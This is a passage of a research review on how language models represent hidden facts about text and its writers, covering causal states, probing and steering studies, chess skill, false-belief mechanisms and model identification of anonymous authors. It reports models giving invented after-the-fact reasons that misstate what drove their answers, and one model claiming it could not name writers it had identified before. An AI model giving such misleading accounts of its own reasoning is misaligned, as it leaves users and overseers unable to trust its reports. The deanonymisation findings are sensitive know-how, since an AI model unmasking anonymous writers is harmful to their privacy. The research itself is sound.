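A single day of fog between clear days rules Carl out for good. Later entries have the same probabilities after every log that contains such a day, so an ideal predictor can treat these logs alike and discard their other details. After "fog, fog" the prediction for the next day is also 0.20, but that log belongs in a different group because the probabilities for its later entries are different.

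These groups are causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same causal state when every possible future is equally probable after either one:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2), for all futures

They measure a predictor's memory in bits, as the uncertainty about which state it is in. They prove that, among predictors as accurate as possible, the one that keeps only the causal states needs less memory than any other. The proofs assume a stationary process, one whose statistics stay the same over time. Documents with a beginning and an end satisfy this assumption only roughly.

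If only the next token mattered, a predictor could merge even more pasts. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines a summary of the past as sufficient in this narrower sense if the next-token probabilities depend on nothing else, so the rest of the past doesn't affect the loss. By that standard, "fog, fog" and "fog, clear" are the same. A predictor that kept only this summary would do badly two days later, unless it could reread the log, as a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) can.

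Shalizi and Crutchfield say that their causal states are "causal" in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only when the whole system is observed. In a text, the writer's mind is unobserved. The causal state after "fog, clear" contains nothing about drowned sailors, although Agnes may have taken the job because she believed in them.

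*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) presents Bender and Koller's problem of missing intents in similar terms. It considers what any system could infer about speakers' intended meanings from only the distribution of the language they use. In the keepers' case, a system could not tell Agnes from Bruno, however many logs it read.

This argument has two limits when applied to ordinary text. First, merging is optional. A network that represented Agnes's theory separately would have the same loss as one that didn't, so the argument gives the minimum an ideal predictor must track without restricting what a trained network represents. Second, the argument covers only beliefs that make no difference to the text, and people often write about their beliefs. If the log had a column for remarks and Agnes wrote in it even once a year, distinguishing her from Bruno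 would improve prediction. An ideal predictor can safely ignore only beliefs that won't affect the rest of the document.

The lighthouse example also gives a precise version of Yudkowsky's claim that predicting can be harder than writing. Carl has to remember only whether today's entry is a copy, which takes one bit of memory. The predictor doesn't know that Carl is writing, so it has to keep track of the odds that he is, which rise by a factor of five with each further pair of fogs and can take infinitely many values. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a general result of computational mechanics that a process that generates data is typically much smaller than anything that can predict the data as well as possible.

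### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such odds. They generated training text from hidden Markov models, which move among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. Their simplest example has three states and repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know where in the pattern the source is. After seeing 1 and then 0, an ideal observer gives probability one half to each of two cases. Either the 0 was the random digit and a fixed 0 comes next, or it was the fixed 0 and a fixed 1 comes next.

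That pair of probabilities is a belief state, which is the predictor's belief about the source. The source is a random process and has no beliefs, so the term does not refer to the writer's beliefs in the sense of grade 2.

In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal observer's belief state is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible texts form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens alone, recorded the 64 activation values in its last layer for every input, and fitted a linear map from these to the three ideal probabilities. The outputs of this map, plotted in the triangle, showed the fractal.

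The researchers ran controls to check whether the fractal was an artefact of the fitting. It emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the prediction loss fell. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The result could still have been a by-product of predicting the next token, so the researchers also tested a source in which many belief states have the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, which gives 36 belief states. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions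 (0.31). The network kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions, like the one between "fog, fog" and "fog, clear". No single layer held all of these distinctions, and the researchers found them only by combining the activity of every layer.

By the four tests, this is strong evidence that an observer can read the ideal odds off a network. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses the representation to update its predictions. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without having the belief states in this linear form. A network can therefore reach low loss without representing them this way.

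The sources were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A complete set of belief states for ordinary language would need more dimensions than a network has, so Shai and colleagues expect a compressed version at best. The network also could not have learned the real source in every detail because, as with Agnes and Bruno, different sources can produce exactly the same text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models do so here, and we can expect the network to recover at most the smallest of them.

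Shai and colleagues suggest treating each kind of user in the training data as a separate source. A network would then have to infer which user is writing and that user's current state. Identifying the user is grade 1. The current state might include an aim or a belief, and inferring that would be grade 2, but none of their experiments had sources with aims.

### When text reveals the concepts behind it

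In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) ask whether next-token prediction is enough for language models in general to recover the hidden concepts behind a text, such as its topic or sentiment. This is a question of identifiability, or whether two different accounts of the hidden variables could fit the same data equally well.

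Their model of how text arises is

p(context, next) = Σ_c p(c) × p(context | c) × p(next | c)

where c is a combination of concepts, each with a limited set of possible values. The concepts can influence one another in any way. Under conditions described below, they prove that the activity in the network's last layer is approximately

activity ≈ A × [log p(c | context), for every combination c] + b

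Here A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. So the network's activity contains a linear mixture of the logarithms of the probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the hidden concepts. If, given the context, that reader would put the odds at 4 to 1 that the writer is of the "whilst" type, the two logarithms differ by 2 bits, and a probe could in principle read off that difference. This would help explain why simple probes and steering work as often as they do.

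The term p(next | c) in the equation leaves out the context, so once the concepts are known, the rest of the text has no further influence on the next token. This assumption is reasonable for a choice between "whilst" and "while". For "19 × 23 =", the concepts would have to include the two numbers or the answer itself, and the theorem doesn't cover how a network could get from the numbers to the answer.

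The result depends on several conditions. The network must already predict the true probabilities, which requires enough data, a flexible enough architecture and successful training. Its vocabulary must include enough tokens whose output weights point in different directions, a mild requirement. The context and next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. Liu and colleagues write ε for the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong, and the approximation holds as ε approaches zero. The proof also compares certain tokens, and switching between them must hardly change the probabilities of the concepts. So the text as a whole must make the concepts nearly certain while each of these tokens gives little evidence about them. This is most plausible for a concept reflected in many words, like a topic.

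For a writer's beliefs and goals, the condition on ε is the hard one to meet. Liu and colleagues name a speaker's intent and tone as concepts that may shape a sentence without being visible in it. In the lighthouse example, once Carl is ruled out, drowned sailors and cold water are equally likely, so ε stays at 0.5 however long the log gets. The theorem still gives a formula for the network's activity, but the error term is not guaranteed to be small.

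Even with a small ε, the concepts may not be separately recoverable. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear mixture invertible, which would mean that the concepts could always be recovered from the activity. The full paper rightly drops the word, since A has a column for every combination of concepts and a row for each number in the network's activity. Twenty yes-or-no concepts already give over a million columns, while typical models have at most a few thousand rows.

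Their experiments support the theory only loosely. In artificial data, a linear classifier recovered the hidden variables more accurately when more of the data was visible, as the theorem implies. They also tested Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models on 27 concepts from earlier work, none of which concerned the writer of a text. Each concept had word pairs that differ only in that concept. They compared the direction in which the pairs differ with the direction a trained classifier used to separate them. The two directions were similar for the same concept and much less similar for different ones. This is a weak test, because a classifier trained to separate pairs will tend to find the direction in which they differ whether or not the theory is correct.

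### The grades at stake

The work of Shai and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues is mainly relevant to grade 1. Both give reasons to expect a network to represent hidden facts about a text's source in a form that probes can read, if the text reveals those facts. Neither covers sources that have goals or how a network computes an answer.

For grade 2, causal states imply that an ideal predictor needs to represent a belief or goal only to the extent that it changes the probable continuations. This requirement is weaker than Andreas's claim that models infer the beliefs and intentions behind a text, but it is consistent with his claim because he says only that models represent them partially.

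Yudkowsky's essay is about grade 3. It gives good reason to think that even the weak form, reaching the writer's answer, can require abilities the writer lacks. Its only argument against the strong form is that a different task makes different methods likely. The theory of causal states provides a better argument. If two pupils use different methods for 19 × 23 but write only their final answers and never make mistakes, their pages have the same continuations, so an ideal predictor can ignore the difference in their steps.

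The difference matters once the pupils make mistakes. A pupil working out 460 − 23 may borrow a ten, forget to take it from the 6, and write 447. This kind of error always adds ten to the answer, so a predictor could learn it as a simple rule. The error from a dropped carry depends on the size of the carry, so to predict it on a new problem the network has to compute the carry, which is one of the pupil's own steps.

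## What models infer about who wrote a text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. The commuter doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 inferred Melbourne because hook turns are particularly common there. Where a writer lives is grade 1 information, and plenty of evidence shows that language models infer such facts. It is harder to establish which cues a model relies on, and whether it uses what it has inferred when it predicts the writer's next words.

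### Personal attributes from Reddit posts

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling what they could infer about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked nine models to infer the same attributes from the comments. The best results matched the labels about 85 per cent of the time on the first guess and about 95 per cent of the time within the top three guesses. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, attributes the 85 per cent to GPT-4.

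The labels are readers' judgments, not facts that the Reddit users supplied. Unlike the models, the readers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in difficult cases. But they could label only what a person can find in the text. They produced 1,184 labels out of a possible 4,160, and rated almost three quarters of them 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of difficulty. The 85 per cent therefore applies to cases in which a careful reader could infer the answer from the comments. GPT-4 could probably infer much less about an average Reddit user.

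Staab and colleagues also found that the models had memorized only a few common web addresses and quotations from the comments. After the researchers ran the comments through anonymization software, the models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, partly from regional slang that the software left in place. So the models were not just repeating facts that the writers had stated outright.

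In an informal 2024 experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from individual dating profiles, and it guessed the writer's gender correctly 86 per cent of the time. It also did much better on education and ethnicity than a baseline that used only population frequencies, but no better than that baseline on age and sexuality. Dating profiles are an easy case because people write them to describe themselves. Accuracy on gender was about ten percentage points lower on student essays about set topics, so subject matter probably accounted for some of the success on the profiles.

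### Naming the writer

Naming a writer is harder than guessing their gender, but pre-training involves a similar task. Articles have bylines and forums show a username beside each comment, so the next token a model must predict is sometimes the writer's name. In 2024, janus reported that GPT-4's base model had named the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, with 92 per cent confidence, as the author of a 300-word comment. Gwern got the same result by pasting in one of his new comments followed by a date and the word "Author". Post-training played no part in either result, so they are more relevant to prediction than a chatbot's behaviour is. But both concern one person, who had written an enormous amount online.

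Bayes' rule connects naming a writer with predicting the writer's words. For an ideal predictor,

log₂ [p(writer | text) / p(writer)] = loss without knowing the writer − loss knowing the writer

where both losses are totals over the whole text. Suppose that 10,000 people are equally likely to have written a passage of 125 words. A predictor that becomes nearly certain of one of them has gained 13.3 bits of evidence, or about a tenth of a bit per word. Knowing the writer's name from the start would have reduced its loss on the passage by the same amount. A writer can therefore be easy to identify from a passage even if knowing who they are improves the prediction of each word only slightly.

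In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes a test she ran in 2026. She gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished draft about political television, and it named her as the author. ChatGPT guessed the commentator Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Piper had switched off the memory feature, and she got the same answer from Claude through the developer interface and on a friend's computer. Claude also named her from a report on a pupil's progress, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel.

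Style alone does not explain these identifications. Piper acknowledges that the opening of a political column narrows the range of likely authors, and that her college essay was about competitive debating, a subject she has since written about. When one reader repeated her test, Claude kept naming Alexander and Yglesias. The reader then noticed that Claude was drawing on a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper instead. Another reader suspected that the model had learned that Piper likes to run this test, and that it named her whenever a text sounded a little like hers.

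Other people who tried the same thing got mixed results. A little-known blogger reported that Opus 4.7 reliably named him from two paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. Someone else had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on style.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used large samples to test whether models can identify a writer. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, which had never made them public, and for 78 per cent of reviews from Nature journals. It also named the username behind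 69 per cent of comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the past year. The Nature reviews and the comments appeared after the model's training data ended.

These results make memorization of the texts an unlikely explanation, and a tendency to guess Piper can't account for thousands of correctly named reviewers. Subject matter must still help identify reviewers, because conferences ask people to review papers in their own field and reviewers may recommend their own work.

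The model also needs to have seen the writer's work before. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 per cent of the stories by writers it reported knowing well, 20 per cent of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Across all kinds of text, it identified the author of fewer than 2 per cent of those by people it reported not knowing at all. We would expect this if the network learned to connect names with writing styles from pages that contained both.

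### Strangers and people like them

A network can treat a writer as a member of some group even if it has never read their work and so can't name them. In the sum over types of writer, a named person is a very narrow type, and a stranger's text spreads the probability over people who write similarly. Something like this happened when Piper showed Claude a friend's messages from a private chat group. Claude failed to identify the friend, who had published little, but it named Piper and another member of the same group. Piper attributes this to friends picking up each other's habits of style.

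Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied errors in matching Reddit comments to the users who wrote them, using a conventional classifier instead of a language model. The classifier compared measurements of style, learned from about 5,000 words per user. With the true author among 4, 8 or 16 candidates, it made mistakes about equally often for men and women, for native and non-native speakers of English, and for two generations. When the researchers removed the true author, so that every answer was wrong, the classifier tended to choose someone of the same gender, generation or language background as the true author. With four candidates, this tendency was not detectable for every group.

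The classifier did this without any information about users' gender or age. It had only learned individual users' habits, and members of a group share some of them. A language model that mistakes one young Reddit user for another may likewise be tracking shared habits without inferring age.

### What a chatbot's answer shows about prediction

People who experiment with these abilities call them truesight. The essay *Truesight* lists mundane explanations that a proper test should exclude. The writer may have stated the inferred fact, mentioned a revealing company or place, or used distinctive formatting, or the model may have seen the author's work during training. The essay proposes masking names, standardizing punctuation, paraphrasing the texts and recruiting authors who have never published. It reports no results of its own.

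Desai and colleagues ran one control of this kind when they asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before 2022. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 and the best OpenAI and Google models that they tested this way changed at most four verdicts on either the prose or the ideas, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed its verdict on the ideas in 30 documents, so it relied on dates much more. The stronger models' explanations had overstated how much the dates affected their verdicts.

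Piper noticed something similar when Claude named her as the writer of the film review. It justified this choice by claiming that people in effective altruism, a movement associated with her, famously love the film. She doubts that they do, and thinks the models detect small habits of prose and invent the reasoning afterwards.

A model may also refuse to name a writer it could identify. When the blogger repeated his jiu-jitsu test with Claude Opus 4.8, the model refused much more often, said it couldn't do the task, and never named him when it did guess. Another writer, whom Opus 4.7 had named without hesitation, needed four turns to get Opus 4.8 to try, and its first twenty guesses didn't include them. Yet Opus 4.8 had earlier identified that writer from 500 words of another text. Users disagreed about whether post-training had suppressed the ability or the newer model had become worse at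 the task, and their tests can't settle this.

*Truesight* recommends making the model choose from a fixed list, or reading the probabilities it assigns to each answer, because both methods depend less on whether the model declines to answer. One commenter on the Opus 4.8 reports proposed a better comparison, which would measure the effect of post-training directly. It requires a model whose developer has released both the base and post-trained versions. The test would give the base model a blog post followed by "Posted by" and check whether it names the author more often than the post-trained version does.

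An assistant that names the writer of an unpublished text without using tools must have learned to connect that style with that name in training. Pre-training is by far the most likely source, because it contains the writing of thousands of reviewers and Redditors. The successes are therefore good evidence of what models can learn by predicting text. Failures are much weaker evidence, because post-training may have taught the model not to answer, and because Laubrock used probes to find information about authorship that his models' answers did not reflect.

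But even the successes don't show that the network identifies the writer whenever it predicts text. It might do so only when someone asks, or when a byline comes next. It may also need to write out its reasoning first. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum hardly changed its accuracy on Redditors who were very familiar to it (88 to 89 per cent), but raised its accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent on those who were only slightly familiar. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't include that reasoning step. A more direct test would measure how much more a base model's loss on a person's text falls after it reads that person's other texts than after it reads someone else's texts on the same subjects.

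### A teenager who writes like an adult

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows that models can badly misread a writer. Three community college students answered an exam question about happiness by hand. A 45-year-old man mentioned hockey season tickets, and a 28-year-old woman listed comforts such as her car and phone. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations, and that he was content but unsure whether he was happy. Lee gave six models the writers' ages and genders and asked them to match each writer to an answer. Random matching would get a third of the assignments right. In a separate condition, she asked the models to estimate the writers' ages without this information.

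| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Teenager's age right without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

In the last column, an estimate counts as right if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Even Fable 5, which was nearly perfect with the list, usually got the age wrong without it. It scored high in the matching task partly because it could rule out the other two writers.

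The weakest models mostly attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Lee concludes that they mistook a formal style for a sign of age. But a good predictor would sometimes make this mistake too. If four out of five answers this formal came from adults, an adult would be the best guess, even though it is wrong here. Lee chose the texts because they run against the stereotype, and repeating the same three in more than a thousand sessions adds no new writers. She also had no human readers for comparison. Her study shows that the models' guesses can depend heavily on formality, but not how often this misleads them about ordinary writers.

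When Lee told the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent. When she instead reminded them that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 63 to 84 per cent and Fable 5 got every match right. The reminder didn't help the three weakest models. A teenager may write formally for a teacher, so a model has to consider what the writer is trying to do (a grade 2 judgment) before it can use the style as evidence of age (a grade 1 judgment).

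After giving the models the right answers, Lee also asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate and most confident model, mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other. Its fluent explanations of its mistakes were not evidence of good judgment, and neither were Claude's reasons for recognizing Piper.

### What chat models represent about their users

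The user is one of the writers in a chatbot conversation. Chen and colleagues took their probing and steering results, described earlier, as evidence that LLaMa2Chat-13B builds an internal model of its user.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes' accuracies with a baseline that used only the wording of the conversations. The baseline scored 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. The best probes had scored 0.98, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97, all within the baseline's margin of error. The probes used for steering did worse than the baseline.

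Part of the problem was that language models had written the conversations. When the baseline was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, its score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Some of what it had learned was therefore GPT-3.5's way of portraying, say, a teenager or a wealthy person. The paper concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the model has a user model, though it may have one. Testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

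Steering doesn't remove the difficulty, because the direction for "female user" might mostly represent the subjects and phrases in the simulated women's conversations. Adding it could then shift the answers as intended even if the network doesn't represent the user's gender.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this line of work to 13 attributes in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It compresses the network's activity into a single "user vector", from which probes recovered the attributes almost as well as from the full activity. This suggests that information about the user fits into a compact form. It doesn't show whether the network itself combines the information this way, since the researchers did the compressing.

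Evidence from another kind of network also supports distinguishing the information probes can read in a network from the information the network uses. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that turn passages into numbers, which a scoring rule then uses to judge whether two passages have the same authors. Probes could read word length, punctuation and other marks of style about equally well at every layer, even in a network with no training in authorship. But when two networks that differed only in their scoring rule searched for an author's other papers, their recall among the first 20 results was 12 and 49 per cent. The probes did not reveal this gap, or that the two networks relied on authorship information at different depths, which the researchers found by swapping activity between passages.

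### Chess players' skill

The clearest case of a network that both represents a fact about the writer and uses it comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the next character in a game written in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They received no rules, picture of the board or information about the players. The chess network Maia-2 has an easier task in this respect because it takes players' ratings as an input.

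The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. None of 100 sampled games matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying memorized games. A probe could identify what was on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

Knowing the players' skill helps predict their moves, because weak and strong players often choose differently in the same position. Chess skill is measured by Elo ratings, and a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent. Karvonen trained a probe on the network's activity between turns 25 and 35 to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The random network's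 activity is a scrambled copy of its input, so a simple classifier can infer a good deal about skill from the moves alone, and training the network added another 21 percentage points.

The task left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are the majority and the hardest to tell apart. When Karvonen instead had a probe estimate the exact rating, its advantage over the random network was less impressive, with an average error of 150 points compared with 215.

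To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added the difference, a "skill" direction, to the network's activity as it played 5,000 games against Stockfish. Draws count as half a win in the results:

| 16-layer network | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
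|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starting board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent is weak evidence because almost any crude interference could make a network play worse. Such interference is much less likely to make it play better. On the randomized boards, adding skill multiplied the win rate by 2.6 and closed about half the gap to the standard board. The smaller, 8-layer network also improved, from 15.7 to 31.3 per cent. Karvonen tried various strengths and layers and reports the best results, which probably overstates the method's effect a little.

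The direction the probe found worked nearly as well, raising the win rate on randomized boards to 42.2 per cent. Unlike in some of the earlier studies, the same direction was useful both for reading the property and for changing the model's behaviour.

Karvonen attributes the poor play on randomized boards to the network treating the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicting the moves such players would make. His probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 randomized games as low-skill. The network could find better moves but gave them too little probability. This is good evidence for janus's claim that a model can be more capable than the writer it is predicting. The network had less unused ability on the standard board. The average rating in its training games was 1690, above its own level, so it was probably already playing about as well as it could.

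The skill direction may instead track the quality of the moves so far, or how strange the position looks. A network that predicts good moves after good moves would behave in much the same way as one that represents a player. One way to separate these possibilities would be to let a strong player take over after the random moves and see whether the probe's estimate of skill rises while the position is still strange. The distinction hardly matters for predicting ordinary games, because strange positions and weak players usually go together.

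Karvonen's probe for the board was most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and his probe for skill at the last layer. He suggests that the network works out the position and some possible moves while estimating the players' skill, then uses that estimate to help predict the move. He did not test this sequence. The skill probes on the random networks also became more accurate at deeper layers, which he calls peculiar and does not explain, so the layer where a probe is most accurate may not reliably show where the network does the corresponding computation.

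The games also give no way to separate skill from intention. Nearly every player is trying to win, so the network could infer weakness from bad moves without modeling what the player wanted. A strong player losing on purpose would leave much the same record as a weak one.

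## Whether models represent beliefs and goals

Psychologists use stories about someone who is mistaken to test whether a child understands belief. For example, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone else moves the book to a basket. John will look in the box because he believes the book is still there. In chess, a player's beliefs about the position don't differ from the facts in this way, because both players can see the whole board.

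Researchers have given language models many stories in which someone is mistaken about a fact, such as where a book is, and some have traced what happens inside a network when it answers correctly. Their results are good evidence that networks track beliefs. But the mistaken person is nearly always a character, and the writer knows where the book is, so the results mostly concern characters' beliefs rather than the writer's.

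### Reading and changing a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each story with a statement that the pitcher contains almond milk or a statement that it contains oat milk. They recorded the activity of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and trained probes to tell whether the statement was true according to Noor and whether it was true according to an all-knowing observer.

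They probed each of the network's attention heads, the parts that move information from one position in the text to another. The probes could read the observer's view from many heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. A single phrase can't explain this result, because the words "does not see" and the statement about the milk are each compatible with either answer about what Noor thinks. The probes could succeed only if the heads' activity already reflected some combination of the two.

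Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for the character, false for the observer". They tested two post-trained models, Mistral and DeepSeek-7B, on two-choice questions about what a character believes. The last column of the table gives the number of stories for which a model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

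| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

In Mistral, the intervention nearly doubled the share of stories with both answers right, which suggests that the network contained information about the character's belief that the model was not using. DeepSeek's result is much weaker. The model improved on stories where the character missed the change but got worse on those where the character saw it, so the intervention may only have made it more likely to answer that the character is mistaken.

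Steering can also work for reasons that have little to do with belief. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered Gemma-3-4B on the same kind of story and raised its accuracy from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. Their probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed that steering mainly increased signals for processing emotion and reduced some for analytical thinking. With two possible answers, 46.7 per cent is no better than guessing, unless their scoring required several correct answers at once.

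Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing observer's view as the model's own, but it is also the view of the story's narrator, who is never wrong. An attention head that tracks this view could be tracking either the facts of the story or the writer's beliefs, and the two can't be told apart using these stories.

### How a network looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a network produces its answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories two people each fill a container. Bob, say, fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The network finds the answer in four steps:

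1. In layers 20 to 34, it marks each character and object by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the cup is the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these marks sit at the word "coffee", beside a mark for "second drink". This ties Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks move to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there find the earlier word that carries matching marks and bring back what is stored beside them, which is the mark "second drink" and not yet the word "coffee".
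4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use "second drink" to find the drink itself and bring back "coffee".

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. It works like a library catalogue, where a reader finds a shelf number and then uses it to find the book. They suggest that training favours lookbacks because the network processes a story before it is clear what will matter later. It can store labelled information where it occurs and fetch it when needed.

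Their best evidence comes from copying activity between stories. They wrote a second story that introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order and used new drinks, so that its answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the activity at its last token into the model's run on the original story. Activity copied from layers after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then it held the drink itself. Activity copied from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. That answer is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it if the copied activity means "first drink".

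Another lookback tracks what the characters can see. The researchers told the models to answer "unknown" when a character doesn't know something, so if Carla can't see Bob, the right answer to what she thinks is in his bottle is "unknown". If the story makes clear that she can see him, the right answer is "beer". The network marks the sentence about who can see whom, and between layers 24 and 31 later tokens use this mark to retrieve information about the person observed. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Bob's order mark, but they can't confirm this from stories with only two characters.

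This account provides the required evidence that a network uses what it represents, and few accounts of belief tracking are as detailed. However, it covers only stories that the models answered correctly, and only post-trained models chosen for their good performance. Most of the mechanism is also general-purpose and would work equally well for tracking whose coat hangs on which hook. Only the last lookback, which depends on what Carla could see, is specific to belief.

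### Belief and reality in base models

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, extended the work to base models. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." followed by either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is" to complete. They randomized the order of the sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned. Models with 3 billion parameters failed a related test, partly because they repeated the last colour, while three with 7 billion passed.

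They found two parts to the mechanism. One holds the colour, whether it is a belief or a fact. When they trained a swap to change answers about Anna's belief, it also changed answers about reality, with 89 to 95 per cent of the effect. The other part acts when the question is asked and selects whose colour to report. To test it, they took part of the model's activity on another text, which asserted a belief about a different object in a different colour, and inserted it at the end of the neutral prompt "The cup is". In every case, the model's answer changed from "red" to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and not to the colour in the other text.

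In OLMo-2-7B, removing the selecting part cut correct answers about belief from 96 to 0 per cent, and removing the separate part for reality cut correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs that the reader must infer. In the inferred case, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping the painter whom Carol sees changed the belief attributed to her in about 99 per cent of cases. The model represented both kinds of belief in largely the same part of its activity. Carol's belief depends on what she has observed, as Andreas's definition requires, whereas the beliefs in his artificial encyclopedia did not.

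These stories are simple, with a handful of colours and a few sentence patterns. The base models needed some worked examples before they answered questions about reality reliably. With Qwen2.5-7B, only one of five story samples passed the researchers' accuracy checks, though all five passed with the 14-billion-parameter version.

There is also evidence that pre-training alone produces such parts. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying networks, reports that Pythia-1B develops attention heads that matter for answering questions about someone's belief when it contradicts a fact the model learned in training. During pre-training, the model's ability to answer these questions changed in step with the effect of switching off the heads. The system found similar heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo.

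### When the wording changes

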